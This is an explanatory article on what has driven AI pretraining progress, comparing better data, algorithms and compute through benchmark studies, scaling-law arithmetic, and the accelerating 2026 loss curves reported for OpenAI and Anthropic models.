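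Better text may matter more than better networks, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods with public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025. They compared scores on ten fairly easy tests, because models trained on different text are hard to compare by loss. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer text helped as much as 12 times the compute would, and newer methods as much as 3.7 times. But GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as these models, and Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models. They also argue that network research mainly contributed by stopping training from breaking down as models grew, which a small-scale comparison can't measure.

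In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which let them place models with no benchmarks in common on one scale. By this measure, algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, well above the earlier estimate of 2.5. But benchmark scores, unlike pretraining loss, also include gains from reinforcement learning.

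None of these figures measures the share of progress due to proof. An improvement counts as algorithmic whether it came from a derivation, like μP, or from trying formulas until one worked, like Shazeer's. Even the corrected division of compute, worth a factor of 3.7, came from fitting curves. A derivation could also have increased the contribution of compute by preventing a large training run from failing.

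### The loss records of 2026

OpenAI's pretraining losses for 13 models show how quickly a trend can change when methods change. Cotra and Denain of METR found a sevenfold acceleration, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

The slowdown follows from the formula. With the exponents corrected in 2024, the excess loss falls with compute as C^(−0.18). If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, 78% of the excess remains after each year. An excess of 0.20 nats would fall by 0.044 in the first year and 0.035 in the second. To make the loss fall seven times as fast through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by at least 4.1⁷, or about 20,000, in a year.

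The break may come partly from an unusually flat slope in the earlier years. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, applying two years of research at once. The way progress was measured could also have made the earlier slope look flatter. *Don't Worry About the Vase* mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in OpenAI's tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a better model could show the same loss per token.

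Anthropic's figures fit the idea of a catch-up. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before. METR also gives a range of four to ten for OpenAI's acceleration, depending on how one fits the trend.

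Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable at the time, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a limit about 300 times GPT-3's training compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, who had worked with Kaplan on the noise scale and the scaling laws, also credited much of the recent gain to better algorithms. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because researchers need it to test their ideas.

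A scaling law fitted in 2020 or 2022 could not have predicted these gains, because its constants describe one combination of network, training algorithm and text. A better combination lowers the whole curve, though the old law may still describe the old methods perfectly. With the exponent above, a method that makes training ten times as efficient removes about a third of the excess loss with no extra compute. Unless outsiders know how much compute produced each result, they can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from more compute and how much from better methods.

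According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but reinforcement learning brought their scores on Anthropic's capability index to 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. GPT-4o had about the same loss as o3 but scored only 127, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

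In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster, but two broad capability indexes continued on their old trends. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers. Besides their loss, models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and getting better at this can raise test scores without lowering the loss. If this kind of improvement drove the indexes before 2026 and lower loss has driven them since, the trend could stay straight even though its cause changed.
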